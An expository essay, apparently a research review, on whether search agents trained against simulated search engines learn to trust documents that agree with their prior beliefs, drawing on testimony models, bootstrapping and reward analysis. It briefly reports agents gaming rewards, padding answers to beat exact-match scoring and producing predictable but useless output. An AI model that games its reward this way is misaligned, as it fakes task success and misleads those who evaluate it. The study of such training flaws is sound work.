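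Models can be confident in the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 15 of the same questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those (67%). Their usual patterns of wrong answers would predict 31%. Average confidence in the shared errors, on a scale up to 1, was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. The sample is small, but confident shared errors are the ones that most need to be checked against an independent source.

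On multiple-choice tests, a model that doesn't know the answer must still pick an option, and some models favour certain letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for sets of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions depended on the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern followed the answer letter when the options were reordered. This pattern depended on one small model, and only a smaller excess remained without it. Some of the agreement in leaderboard data may therefore come from shared guessing habits, whereas a simulator writing a document has no lettered options to choose from.

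There is less evidence from free writing, but it also suggests that models share errors. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined cases where models writing Rust programs referred to code that does not exist. Of the non-existent modules, 55% were invented by more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The models had no list of wrong names to choose from, so they are unlikely to have invented the same ones by chance. A possible cause, according to the paper, is gaps in the training data, which would lead different models to similar confusions.

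*HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual question answering, compared which questions models got wrong. The overlap was 66% for two DeepSeek models and 67% for two versions of Grok 4, but often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models. This fits the idea that models from the same family share more errors, but GPT-5 also made fewer errors overall. Two models can also miss the same question with different wrong answers.

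The highest correlation between models' errors comes from forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical among people. This is weaker evidence about false factual beliefs, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from other research.

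### Errors that almost every model makes

Very few errors are common to all models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) put 2,925 questions to eight model set-ups and found 1,489 that at least one set-up missed, but only ten that all eight missed. Most of the ten were biographical questions, on subjects such as education and awards, in which a strong association pointed to the wrong person. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on six of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper considers four of the six to be genuine errors and traces each to a convention or rule of thumb the models shared. In one of these, about a particle accelerator, all four models set up the problem the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

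A closed loop requires only two models to share an error, so it may not be rare even though these numbers are small. The numbers do suggest having simulators from several developers each write some of the documents. At least one simulator would then be right on nearly all questions, although the agent would have to work out which one.

Some shared errors come from texts that people wrote. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used documents, such as European Union laws, that their publishers later corrected. It asked five models 59 questions on which the original and corrected versions differ. More than half of the answers matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version, and on three questions all five models gave it. One of those three concerned a safety test for plastics that touch food. All five models said the test was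 not mandatory, which matches the law as first printed, but the corrected law requires it.

### Documents written by people

A stored document can contain the same error the agent makes if the agent learned it from that document or a copy. Searching a corpus containing the misprinted law would then return the agent's mistake, just as a simulator would. But a corpus can also contain the correction, and a search can find it even if the agent never learned it in training. Searching human-written documents should therefore be the least closed of the arrangements, though the documents are not fully independent of the agent.

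The search strongly affects how often such documents contradict a model. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) used test sets that pair each question with a human-written passage containing the answer. Three models answered without the passage, and the study kept the wrong answers that the passage contradicted. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the passage gives cholera. Depending on the model, the passage contradicted the answers to 39% to 54% of all questions in Natural Questions. The range was 57% to 69% in HotpotQA and only 15% to 33% in TriviaQA, where the models answered more questions correctly. The right passage was always supplied, so these figures measure how often a perfect search would have something to correct.

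Real searches correct far fewer errors. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten Google passages for each of about 1,000 questions. The model answered each question with and without the passages, and exactly one of the two answers was right on 19.2% of questions. In 52.6% of those cases, or about 10% of all questions, the right answer was the one based on the passages. Without the passages, the model was wrong on 45.5% of questions, so the search led it to correct about 22% of its errors. The search may have returned the right information for a larger share of them, because this calculation leaves out true passages that the model ignored or misread.

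Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested two newer agents on 25 or 26 difficult questions that each had answered wrongly without searching. The agents searched a frozen corpus of about 100,000 documents. A page with the right answer appeared in their results in 31% to 44% of attempts, depending on the agent and whether the conversation already contained its wrong answer. The agents opened a decisive source in only 8% to 32% of attempts. Even when Pagadala and colleagues put the right page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source less than half the time.

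By these estimates, real search corrects between a fifth and a half of a model's errors, which is no better than the 40% in the overlapping column of the worked example. But when real search fails to correct an agent, it usually leaves the agent's belief unchanged, whereas a simulator with overlapping errors gives the agent a document that repeats the mistake. About 70% of the Google passages in Wang and colleagues' study did not contain the answer, and when none of the ten passages did, conflicts with the model's own answer were relatively uncommon. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that such passages were mostly irrelevant, not wrong.

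### When the simulator knows the answer

The worked example assumes that the simulator's documents reflect only what it learned in training. ZeroSearch puts the reference answer in the simulator's prompt, so this assumption fails and the second claim is much weaker. Even if the simulator and the agent share many errors, a useful document can still contradict the agent on the exact point that the reward scores.

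Without search, Qwen2.5-7B got 15.2% of the questions right on average across ZeroSearch's seven test sets, including 11.6% on Natural Questions and 16.4% on HotpotQA, the two datasets that also supply the training questions. The model could answer more questions than this score suggests, since exact match can reject a correct answer with an extra word in it, and reinforcement learning without any search raised the average to 27%. Even then, its answers to most questions were wrong or missing. The supplied answer contradicts the agent where it holds a false belief and gives it new information where it has no real belief, but the accuracy figures don't show how common each case is.

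The noise schedule gives a rough upper limit on the correction rate for final answers. If every useful document contained the reference answer and no noisy one did, the rate for a seven-billion-parameter agent would start at 100%, average about 71% over the run, and end at 25%. The true figures must be lower, because a useful document about an intermediate step need not mention the final answer. Even so, for most of its training the agent may well encounter the correct final answer more often than it would on the real web, if the 22% and the 31% to 44% are representative.

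The rest of each result stays closed. It comes mostly from the simulator's weights, so how often it corrects the agent's errors depends on how many of those errors the simulator shares. The same is true when an agent looks up something its training question didn't ask about. In *SSRL* the whole result is closed, as it would be with any simulator that works without reference answers.

Intermediate facts are the most important of the closed parts, because a research agent spends much of its effort on them. If the agent and the simulator both wrongly identify Alfred Novello as Clara Novello's father, every simulated document about him can repeat the agent's error.

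Sun and colleagues do not report how often their simulator and agents share errors of this kind, but it would not be hard to measure. A researcher could ask both models for intermediate facts from HotpotQA's Wikipedia paragraphs, without showing them any documents, and count how many of the agent's errors the simulator corrects and how many it repeats.

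## When agreement with a prior belief is evidence

The third claim in the worry is that a search agent comes to rely on the agreement cue, treating a document's agreement with its prior as a sign that the document is correct. This isn't obviously a mistake. People trust a stranger more when he is right about things they already know, and a patient is reassured when a second doctor gives the same diagnosis. Whether agreement deserves any weight depends on how the source came to agree. Philosophers and psychologists usually discuss this question under the heading of testimony.

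### What an agreeing witness adds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence E should change the odds of a claim H:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, call this ratio a natural measure of the quality of evidence. When the evidence is somebody's agreement, the ratio is the probability that the person would agree if the belief were true, divided by the probability that they would agree if it were false.

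Suppose a traveller is 60% sure, from memory, that the last train leaves at 10.40. A stranger who has looked it up for himself also says 10.40. Strangers like him are right 80% of the time, and when they are wrong, they say 10.40 one time in ten. If 10.40 is right, she had an 80% chance of hearing it from him. If it is wrong, she had a chance of one tenth of 20%, or 2%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 40, which raises her odds from 1.5 to 60, or about 98% sure.

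Now suppose the stranger didn't look anything up and is repeating what the traveller told his friend an hour ago. He would say 10.40 whether or not it was right, so the ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 60%. If she doesn't know which kind of stranger she has met, her confidence should be somewhere between the values for the two cases.

| Chance that the stranger got the time from her | Likelihood ratio | Her belief after he agrees |
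|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 98% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 91% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 73% |
| 100% | 1 | 60% |

When two people agree on an exact time, their agreement is strong evidence only because people who err independently rarely make the same mistake. Even a modest chance that one copied the other removes much of the agreement's value as evidence.

The stranger might have read the same poster as the traveller. Suppose there is a 75% chance that she remembers the poster correctly and an 80% chance that the poster is up to date, so her confidence starts at 60%. His agreement makes it almost certain that she remembers the poster correctly, so her confidence can rise towards 80%. Agreement from more readers of the poster can't raise it above 80%, because they would also agree if the poster were out of date.

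Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) also uses a train timetable, in section 265. Someone unsure of a departure time checks it by recalling how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein objects that the remembered page can't confirm the time if there is no way to test the memory of the page. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its news is true. A second copy might reveal a smudged digit in the first, but it will repeat the reporter's mistakes. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to something independent". Picturing the page may still help someone remember the time, much as writing a document first helped InstructGPT answer questions, but this recalls a belief without checking it.

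The same arithmetic applies to the worked example of an agent that is right on 60 of 100 questions and two simulators that are each right on 70. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, so the agent and a simulator give the same answer whenever both are wrong. If the simulator's errors are independent of the agent's, the two agree on 54 questions, and the agent is right on 42 of those, or 78%. If their errors overlap as in the example, they agree on 78 questions, and the agent is right on 54 of those, or 69%. So the agent agrees more often with the simulator whose errors overlap with its own, but that agreement is weaker evidence that the agent is right.

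The agent disagrees with the overlapping simulator less often than with the independent one, but those disagreements are more informative. The agent is right in only 27% of them, compared with 39% of its disagreements with the independent simulator. When a source usually shares a reader's mistakes, its disagreement is stronger evidence that the reader is wrong.

### A witness of unknown reliability

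Unlike the traveller, readers often don't know how often a source is right, so they have to judge the source and the claim together. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this problem, which *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains and tests. In the model, a witness is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser. A reliable witness affirms a claim only if it is true, while a randomiser affirms it with a fixed probability, a, whether or not it is true.

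Let h be the listener's belief in the claim before the report, and r the probability that the witness is reliable. From the listener's point of view, a reliable witness will affirm the claim with probability h, because that is the chance that it is true. The likelihood ratio for reliability is therefore h/a:

new odds of reliability = r / (1 − r) × h / a

Trust rises if the listener thought the claim more probable than a, and falls if less. The listener's belief in the claim becomes

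h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Merdes and colleagues set a to 0.5 by default, which means that an unreliable source reports as if by tossing a coin. For example, an acquaintance who is 60% likely to be reliable says that snow closed the airport yesterday. In July, the listener might have thought the closure 5% likely. The report should raise that probability to 17% and lower trust in the acquaintance from 60% to 13%. In a snowy January, when the listener already thought the closure 90% likely, the same report should raise that probability to 97% and trust to 73%. It is rational to trust the acquaintance less in July because a true report of snow was so unlikely then.

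The value of a matters as much as the value of h. A source that answers by coin toss gives any particular yes-or-no answer half the time, but one that invents a singer's birthplace will rarely name McComb. If an unreliable source would give that answer with probability a = 0.01, a claim that started at 5% raises trust from 60% to 88%, and belief in the claim rises to 89%. An improbable report should lower trust only if an unreliable source would be more likely than a reliable one to make it. An unreliable source that associates perfume with Beyoncé may well answer Houston, so agreement on Houston is poor evidence that a source is reliable.

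In *Testimony* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann discuss "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses inspire more confidence with an implausible report than with a plausible one. Their model can produce this effect. Suppose two witnesses are each only 30% likely to be reliable, and unreliable witnesses choose at random among the possible answers. If there are two equally likely answers and both witnesses choose the same one, it is right with a probability of 78%. If there are 100 equally likely answers, each starts at 1%, but two matching reports raise it to 95%, because witnesses who answer at random rarely agree. If the second witness only copied the first, the probability rises to just 31%.

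People seem to reason in roughly this way. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* recounts earlier experiments by Collins and colleagues, which found that people rate a source as less reliable when it makes implausible claims, and change their minds less for sources they distrust. In one of those experiments, reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), belief in a claim fell when an unreliable source asserted it. A report from a source that answers at random should not change belief, so the participants may have thought that some sources tend to be wrong.

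### How judging sources by fit entrenches an error

Hahn and colleagues distinguish two ways to estimate a source's reliability. An outcome-based estimate compares the source's reports with what turns out to be true, as when the makers of a pregnancy test count how many women with positive results are pregnant. A belief-based estimate compares the source's reports with what the reader already believes. This method works for any source on any subject, including one-off events that nobody can check later, but it is only as accurate as the reader's beliefs.

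The danger is greatest when a reader makes belief-based estimates repeatedly. Merdes and colleagues describe a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which the reader revises both belief and trust after every report. A source's reliability is the probability that it reports correctly, and it can be anything from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). If m is the average of the reader's estimate and the source affirms a claim, the reader's belief in it becomes

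mh / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h))

Reports that fit the reader's beliefs raise m, and reports that don't fit lower it. If m drops below one half, the reader treats each report as evidence that its claim is false.

Suppose a reader gives a true claim a probability of 10%, and a source then tells her five times that it is true. Her estimate of the source's reliability starts at an average of two thirds, as in the main simulations. The table applies Olsson's equations to her and compares her with a reader who never revises her trust in the source and one who applies Bayes' rule to all the reports at once.

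| True reports so far | Trust, if revised each time | Belief in the truth, trust revised each time | Belief in the truth, trust fixed | Belief in the truth, all reports weighed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 55% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 47% | 21% | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 41% | 19% | 47% | 31% |
| 4 | 36% | 14% | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | 31% | 8% | 78% | 40% |

After five true reports, the reader who revises her trust each time is more convinced of the falsehood than at the start. Her false belief lowers her trust, which weakens the effect of the next report, and then the same belief lowers her trust again, so she counts her prior many times. Merdes and colleagues attribute this error to treating belief and trust as independent after a report has linked them. The reader in the last column avoids it by going back to her original estimates and weighing all the reports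 together. Merdes and colleagues doubt that people could do this in practice, because they would have to remember every report.

That example starts from a confident false belief. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) tested the strategy more widely by simulation in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, and Merdes and colleagues describe the set-up. Each simulated reader began with no opinion about a claim and received ten reports from one source. The source's true reliability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 1,000 runs for every combination of settings. One reader followed Olsson's model, and another kept trust fixed at 0.66.

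The two readers ended up almost equally accurate, so judging the source by how well its claims fit the reader's beliefs gained nothing over assuming that it was fairly reliable. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) points out that the reader who revised trust did slightly worse when the source was usually right. Neither reader did well when the source was usually wrong, because both began by trusting it, and a reader with no other information can't tell a consistently wrong source from a consistently right one.

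In some simulations, the readers knew the base rate (how often claims of that kind are true), but this helped only in some cases. The reader that judged a source by how well its reports fit prior belief estimated reliability better, and was more accurate when the source was usually wrong. But when nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, it almost ignored the reports, so with a highly reliable source it did worse than the reader with fixed trust. This is a serious weakness in a search agent, because a good source is most useful when the usual answer is wrong.

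Von Sydow and colleagues also simulated networks of 50 agents who exchanged opinions about a true claim. In some runs, agents who judged sources by how well their claims fit the agents' own beliefs split into stable camps with opposite beliefs. Hahn and colleagues later found that such agents could reach opposite extremes even without communicating, while isolated agents with fixed trust never did. All the agents started undecided and with the same trust, so chance differences in the evidence they received must have made them diverge.

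Rejecting evidence that conflicts with prior beliefs can still be wise, depending on what kind of errors the evidence contains. Trpin and Justin's *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* contrasts two episodes in physics. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists doubted the result because it contradicted relativity, and the cause turned out to be a faulty cable connection. Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge was slightly off because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters played down better measurements that disagreed with his, so the error took decades to correct.

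Trpin and Justin simulated agents learning the probabilities of a few linked events, such as rain and wet grass. Some agents rejected any batch of observations that would make their beliefs less coherent. Rejecting these batches helped when many observations contained random errors and the agents' initial beliefs were already fairly accurate. It almost always hurt when some of the observations came from a systematically biased source. In one such case, an agent that rejected these batches moved away from the truth, while an agent that accepted everything moved towards it. The errors that a simulator shares with an agent are also systematic, and this kind of filter would let them through because they fit the agent's beliefs.

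### Certifying a gauge by its own readings

In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel (2000), which Titelbaum (2010) sets out step by step, a driver named Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no reason to think it is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads full and believes that the tank is full. From these two facts, as she takes them to be, she deduces that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is always right and therefore reliable, although she has never checked the tank any other way.

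Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it, because each of Roxanne's steps seems sound on that view. Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think it reliable. In one of his examples, a person tests her own colour vision by looking at coloured things and noting that each has the colour it appears to have.

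Roxanne's long record of matches is no evidence that the gauge works. She compares each reading with a belief that she took from the same reading, so she would record a match every time whether the gauge worked or was stuck, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

Philosophers disagree about which step to reject. One option is to deny that the gauge justifies any belief about the fuel until Roxanne has separate grounds to trust it. This works for gauges, but a person can't check her senses and memory without using them, so the same rule could leave her with no justified beliefs. Cohen instead distinguishes simple "animal" knowledge from "reflective" knowledge, which requires some grasp of the source's reliability. Markie, in *Easy knowledge*, proposes a solution that doesn't need this distinction, and questions whether the bootstrapping case is possible as Cohen describes it.

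Other replies target the reasoning itself. Titelbaum objects to "no-lose" investigations, which can support a conclusion but could never have counted against it. Jonathan Weisberg would forbid reasoners from using such conclusions as new evidence. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp argue that a blanket ban is too strict and that fairly modest restrictions are enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no reply is completely satisfactory. Even so, Titelbaum's objection gives a usable way to test any source, by asking whether the check could have come out against it.

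### How far a simulator resembles the gauge

A simulator is most like Roxanne's gauge when it supplies facts that are not in its prompt. If an agent believes that Alfred Novello was Clara's father and a simulated document repeats this, the agent and the simulator may both have learned it from the same training text. In that case, their agreement is little evidence that the claim is true.

Even here, the comparison with Roxanne is imperfect, because a simulator can contradict an agent wherever their errors differ, while her gauge could never contradict the beliefs she took from it. The simulator is more like the stranger who may have got the time from the traveller. How much its agreement counts as evidence depends on how often it repeats the agent's errors. Unrelated models share errors well above the rate expected by chance, but far from always.

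The comparison also fails because training usually has an outside score. ZeroSearch's reference answers come from outside the loop, so scoring an attempt against them is like looking inside the tank at the end of a trip. An agent could in principle use the scores to estimate how often it is right when a document agrees with its prior. *SSRL*'s variant without reference answers is much closer to Roxanne's case, because neither has an outside check.

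An outside score removes only part of the problem, because it covers only the final answer and may not expose a shared error about an intermediate fact, such as who Clara's father was. The agent could also learn from the score only how much the simulator's agreement is worth, and it may not learn even that. Agreement from web pages could be worth more than the simulator's if the pages are more independent of the agent, or less if they are less accurate.

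### Justified and unjustified use of the agreement cue

Suppose an agent believes an answer, b, with probability h, and then reads a document that also gives b. If h is high and the agent is well calibrated (right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure), it can justifiably conclude that the document is probably right on this point. This holds even if the document's author copied b from the agent. But in that case the document's credibility comes from the agent's prior, so the agreement is no reason for the agent to become more confident in b.

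To become more confident in b, the agent needs evidence that goes beyond its prior. The odds of b should change only by the ratio

P(document gives b | b is true) / P(document gives b | b is false)

Shared errors raise the denominator of this fraction and bring the ratio closer to 1. The agent needs a reason to think an unreliable source would have been less likely to give b before it trusts the source more on other questions. It has no such reason if an unreliable source would probably have made the same mistake as the agent.

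The agreement cue is justified when the agent gives agreement no more weight than these ratios allow for the kind of source it is reading, estimates the ratios from something other than its belief in b, and counts its prior only once. It is unjustified when the agent treats a source that shares its errors as independent, or repeatedly uses the same belief to lower its trust in a source. So an agent that is 90% sure can reasonably doubt a single document that contradicts it, but should still become a little less sure. Several independent documents that agree on a different answer should usually change its mind.

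In the example with 100 questions, an agent that starts 60% sure and finds that the overlapping simulator agrees should become 69% sure. If it becomes 78% sure, it has treated the simulator's errors as independent of its own.

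## What the reward teaches an agent about agreement

An outcome reward does not directly credit an agent for weighing its sources well. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can ignore a conflict between sources and score as well as one that resolves it. An agent learns about agreement only because some ways of using documents produce more correct answers than others. A first test of the third claim is therefore to work out which way of using documents gets the most reward.

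### Three ways to use a document

Suppose an agent has a prior answer to a question, and its search returns a document that states an answer. A copying agent gives the document's answer. A memory agent ignores the document and gives its prior answer. An agreement agent accepts the document's answer if it matches its prior answer, and otherwise searches again and gives whatever answer the second document states.

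The agreement agent needs that second search. If it instead answered from its prior whenever a document disagreed, its answer would always match its prior, and it would earn the same reward as the memory agent.

Suppose the agent's prior is right 40% of the time, and half of all documents contain the correct answer, whether or not the agent is right. Out of 100 questions, the agent and the document are both right on 20, only the agent is right on 20, only the document is right on 30, and both are wrong on 30. If their answers match in 5% of the cases where both are wrong, the two agree on 1.5 wrong answers and 20 right ones, so a document that agrees with the agent is right 20/21.5, or 93%, of the time. They disagree on the other 78.5 questions, and the document is right on 30 of those, or 38%.

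| Out of 100 questions | Wrong documents repeat the agent's error 5% of the time | Wrong documents repeat it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 20 | 20 |
| Agree, both wrong | 1.5 | 15 |
| Disagree, document right | 30 | 30 |
| Disagree, document wrong | 48.5 | 35 |
| Chance that an agreeing document is right | 93% | 57% |
| Chance that a disagreeing document is right | 38% | 46% |
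| Copying agent's correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| Memory agent's correct answers | 40 | 40 |
| Agreement agent's correct answers | 59 | 52.5 |

The last row assumes that the second document also has an even chance of being right, whether or not the first is right. A simulator might well repeat the first document's answer in the second. If it always did, the agreement agent would earn only 50, the same as the copying agent.

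Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same question rather than whole policies. After an agreeing document, some attempts will stop and answer while others search again. In the left-hand column, stopping succeeds 93% of the time and searching again 50%, so training strongly favours stopping. In the right-hand column, stopping succeeds 57% of the time, and its advantage shrinks from 43 points to seven. So if the reference answers are true, an agent in a more closed loop should learn to rely on agreement less. The third claim predicts the opposite.

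Agreement can even become worthless. If h is the chance that the prior is right, d the share of documents that are right, and s the share of wrong documents that repeat the agent's error when the agent is wrong, agreement makes a document more credible only if

hd / (hd + (1 − h)(1 − d)s) > d, which simplifies to s < h / (1 − h)

For the agent above, the limit is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. For an agent that is right 27% of the time, like Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning without search, it is 37%. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% or 60% of the time, depending on the leaderboard. Both rates exceed 37%, so on hard questions a match with a document written only from a simulator's weights might be no evidence that the document is right. This inference is rough because models writing freely have more ways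 to differ, and because some questions are easy for both models, which makes agreement more informative than the formula implies.

The incentive is different in ZeroSearch because the simulator is given the reference answer. A document that answers the training question is therefore nearly always right, whether or not the agent already believed the answer, so copying that answer earns the most reward. An agent trained this way should become too trusting of documents in general, without favoring those that agree with it.

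### Who supplies the correct answers

These calculations assume that the reference answers are true. Suppose instead that the reference answers in the right-hand column contain the same error on all 15 questions where the agent and the document are both wrong. All 35 agreements then earn the reward, and the agent learns that agreement never fails, although an agreeing document is right only 57% of the time. Under these conditions the third claim is correct. Training also penalises the agent for believing a true source, because an agent that follows another document stating the truth about one of those 15 questions scores zero.

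Careful checking can keep such errors rare. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test set that includes only questions to which two people gave the same answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and the paper used the mismatches to estimate an error rate of about 3%. Other collections contain cruder mistakes. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found that WebQSP gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as Peru's current president.

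The Murray error is unlikely to reward a shared belief, because no agent would think 2005 is a place. An outdated answer such as Humala is more of a problem, because a model trained on text from the same period may give it too.

ZeroSearch compares an agent's answer with the reference by counting words. Sun and colleagues first tried exact match, but the agents learned to pad their answers, so they switched to

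reward = 2 × IN / (PN + RN)

where IN is the number of words the two answers share, PN the number in the agent's answer and RN the number in the reference. "London" earns 2/3 when the reference is "London, England". A formula like this has no beliefs, so it can favour a shared error only if the reference already contains one.

Model-written answers are riskier because a developer who asks a model to write questions and answers from memory puts that model's beliefs into the reward, and an agent from the same family may share many of them. Having the model search first should help, and *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) offers some evidence that it does. The agent in that study was trained to write long reports, which have no single correct answer, so a model wrote a checklist for grading each one. When the model wrote from memory, only 22% of the checklist items made specific claims, and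 those claims scored 0.94 for factuality. When it searched first, the figures were 56% and 0.97. Items written during training, using the agent's own search results, scored 1.00 for factuality.

A language model also scored factuality, so an error it shared with the checklist's writer would have passed as true. If a simulator replaced the real web, checklist items based on the agent's search results could also bring the simulator's errors into the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* avoids both problems in its fictional worlds, where a model writes the questions but the answers come from a database query.

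The loop is most closed when the agent is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, as in *SSRL*'s variant without reference answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the most common answer is wrong, attempts that give it earn reward and correct attempts earn nothing, so the wrong answer becomes even more common. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this happening to a small model on competition mathematics. The share of attempts that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

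Such training often works even though many of the labels are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson (2026) explains that every question updates the same weights, so a wrong label does lasting harm only if other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction. In the five models Wilson measured, the errors from majority votes pushed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out.

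Separate false beliefs, such as one about a perfume and another about a composer's family, would probably cancel out in the same way. But an agent can apply the habit of accepting whatever agrees with the prior to every question, so labels that reward this habit should push in a consistent direction. This is an extrapolation from Wilson's result, but it suggests that reference answers with shared errors could more easily teach an agent to rely on agreement than to believe any particular falsehood.

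### Graders with beliefs of their own

Many developers use a language model to grade answers because it can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. The grader normally sees the reference answer but may not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four question sets. They replaced the true reference with a false one and asked the models to grade answers strictly against it. Some replacements were plausible, and others were random answers of the same type.

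GPT-4o's accuracy in grading answers to science questions fell from 99% to 77% when the reference answers were replaced with plausible false ones, and to 50% when the replacements were random. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. This problem almost disappeared when the false reference matched the grader's own answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving more detailed instructions did not solve it. *Task Matters* (2025) also warns that graders may favour their own knowledge.

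In a closed loop, the reference would be true and the grader's belief false, but the two would still conflict. A grader that links Curious to Beyoncé could mark "McComb" wrong even when the reference gives it as the correct answer. Larger graders were not consistently less prone to this error, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any condition, and at most 1.3 with plausible replacements. Shared beliefs are therefore probably a minor source of false reward when the grader is as reliable as GPT-5 and has a true reference. Without a reference, a grader can rely only on its own beliefs and any documents it receives.

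### Loss masking and model collapse

Loss masking is the usual name for leaving search results out of the training update, as Search-R1 and ZeroSearch do. In simplified form, the update raises

Σ m_t · A · log π(y_t | everything before y_t)

where y_t is the token at position t and A is how much better the attempt scored than expected. The mask m_t, as *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) defines it, is 1 if the agent wrote the token and 0 if it came from outside. A simulated document still affects the agent through "everything before y_t", because the agent reads it before writing.

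Developers adopted masking to keep training stable, and any protection from false documents is a side effect. Jin and colleagues report steadier training with masking, as well as the higher accuracy described earlier. The benefit was smaller in ZeroSearch, where Sun and colleagues' agent based on Llama-3.2-3B averaged 36.1% with masking and 34.5% without it.

Simulated search differs from model collapse mainly because of masking. Model collapse can occur when each model in a series trains on text that the previous one generated. Each model learns to reproduce its training text, so errors build up and rare facts drop out. Masking lets a search agent read generated text without learning to reproduce it, and ZeroSearch's simulator stays fixed, so its errors do not grow from one round to the next. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) instead uses "model collapse" to mean the decline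 that follows when a model earns reward for agreeing with itself. In that paper, training stayed stable when the labels came from a fixed earlier copy of the model.

Some developers leave some outside text unmasked. *ECHO* (2026) trains command-line agents to predict the terminal's output as well as to choose commands. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) also trains terminal agents on what they observe. Its agents predicted terminal output better than the untrained model did, while agents trained only on their own commands predicted most of it worse. Applied to simulated search, the same method would teach an agent to write the simulator's false statements.

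The reward might also favour agreement more directly. When *ECHO* gave prediction too much weight, some agents learned to produce predictable but useless output. A search agent trained the same way might prefer queries whose results it could already guess, although nobody appears to have tested this.

### Can false facts still get in?

The Qwen team warned in June 2026 that when a simulator imitates a real search engine, the agent may come to believe facts that the simulator made up. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives this risk as a reason for using fictional worlds. Its search experiments don't test for the risk, because they compare fictional worlds with a live search engine and not with an imitation of the real web.

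With masking, a false fact can enter the agent's weights only if the agent restates it. Even then, the false sentence becomes more likely on average only if attempts that include it do better than the alternatives. Suppose some attempts at the Clara Novello question name Alfred as her father and others name Vincent. If both groups reach "London, England" equally often, the updates will tend to cancel out.

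Training favors a false statement if accepting it makes the agent more likely to succeed. This could happen if an agent that doubts the document uses up its searches looking for confirmation and never gives an answer. Even then, training mainly makes the agent more likely to write the statement when the document is in its context. For the agent to state it later from memory, what it learned would have to carry over to contexts without the document.

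The number of repetitions also matters. A ZeroSearch run has 200 steps of 64 questions each, or 12,800 questions, drawn from two datasets that together contain well over 100,000. Most questions would therefore appear at most once. Wilson found that the update from a question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and that nearly all of the rest comes from updates on other questions. An isolated falsehood should therefore have little effect on the model, but one that appeared in answers to many questions could have more.

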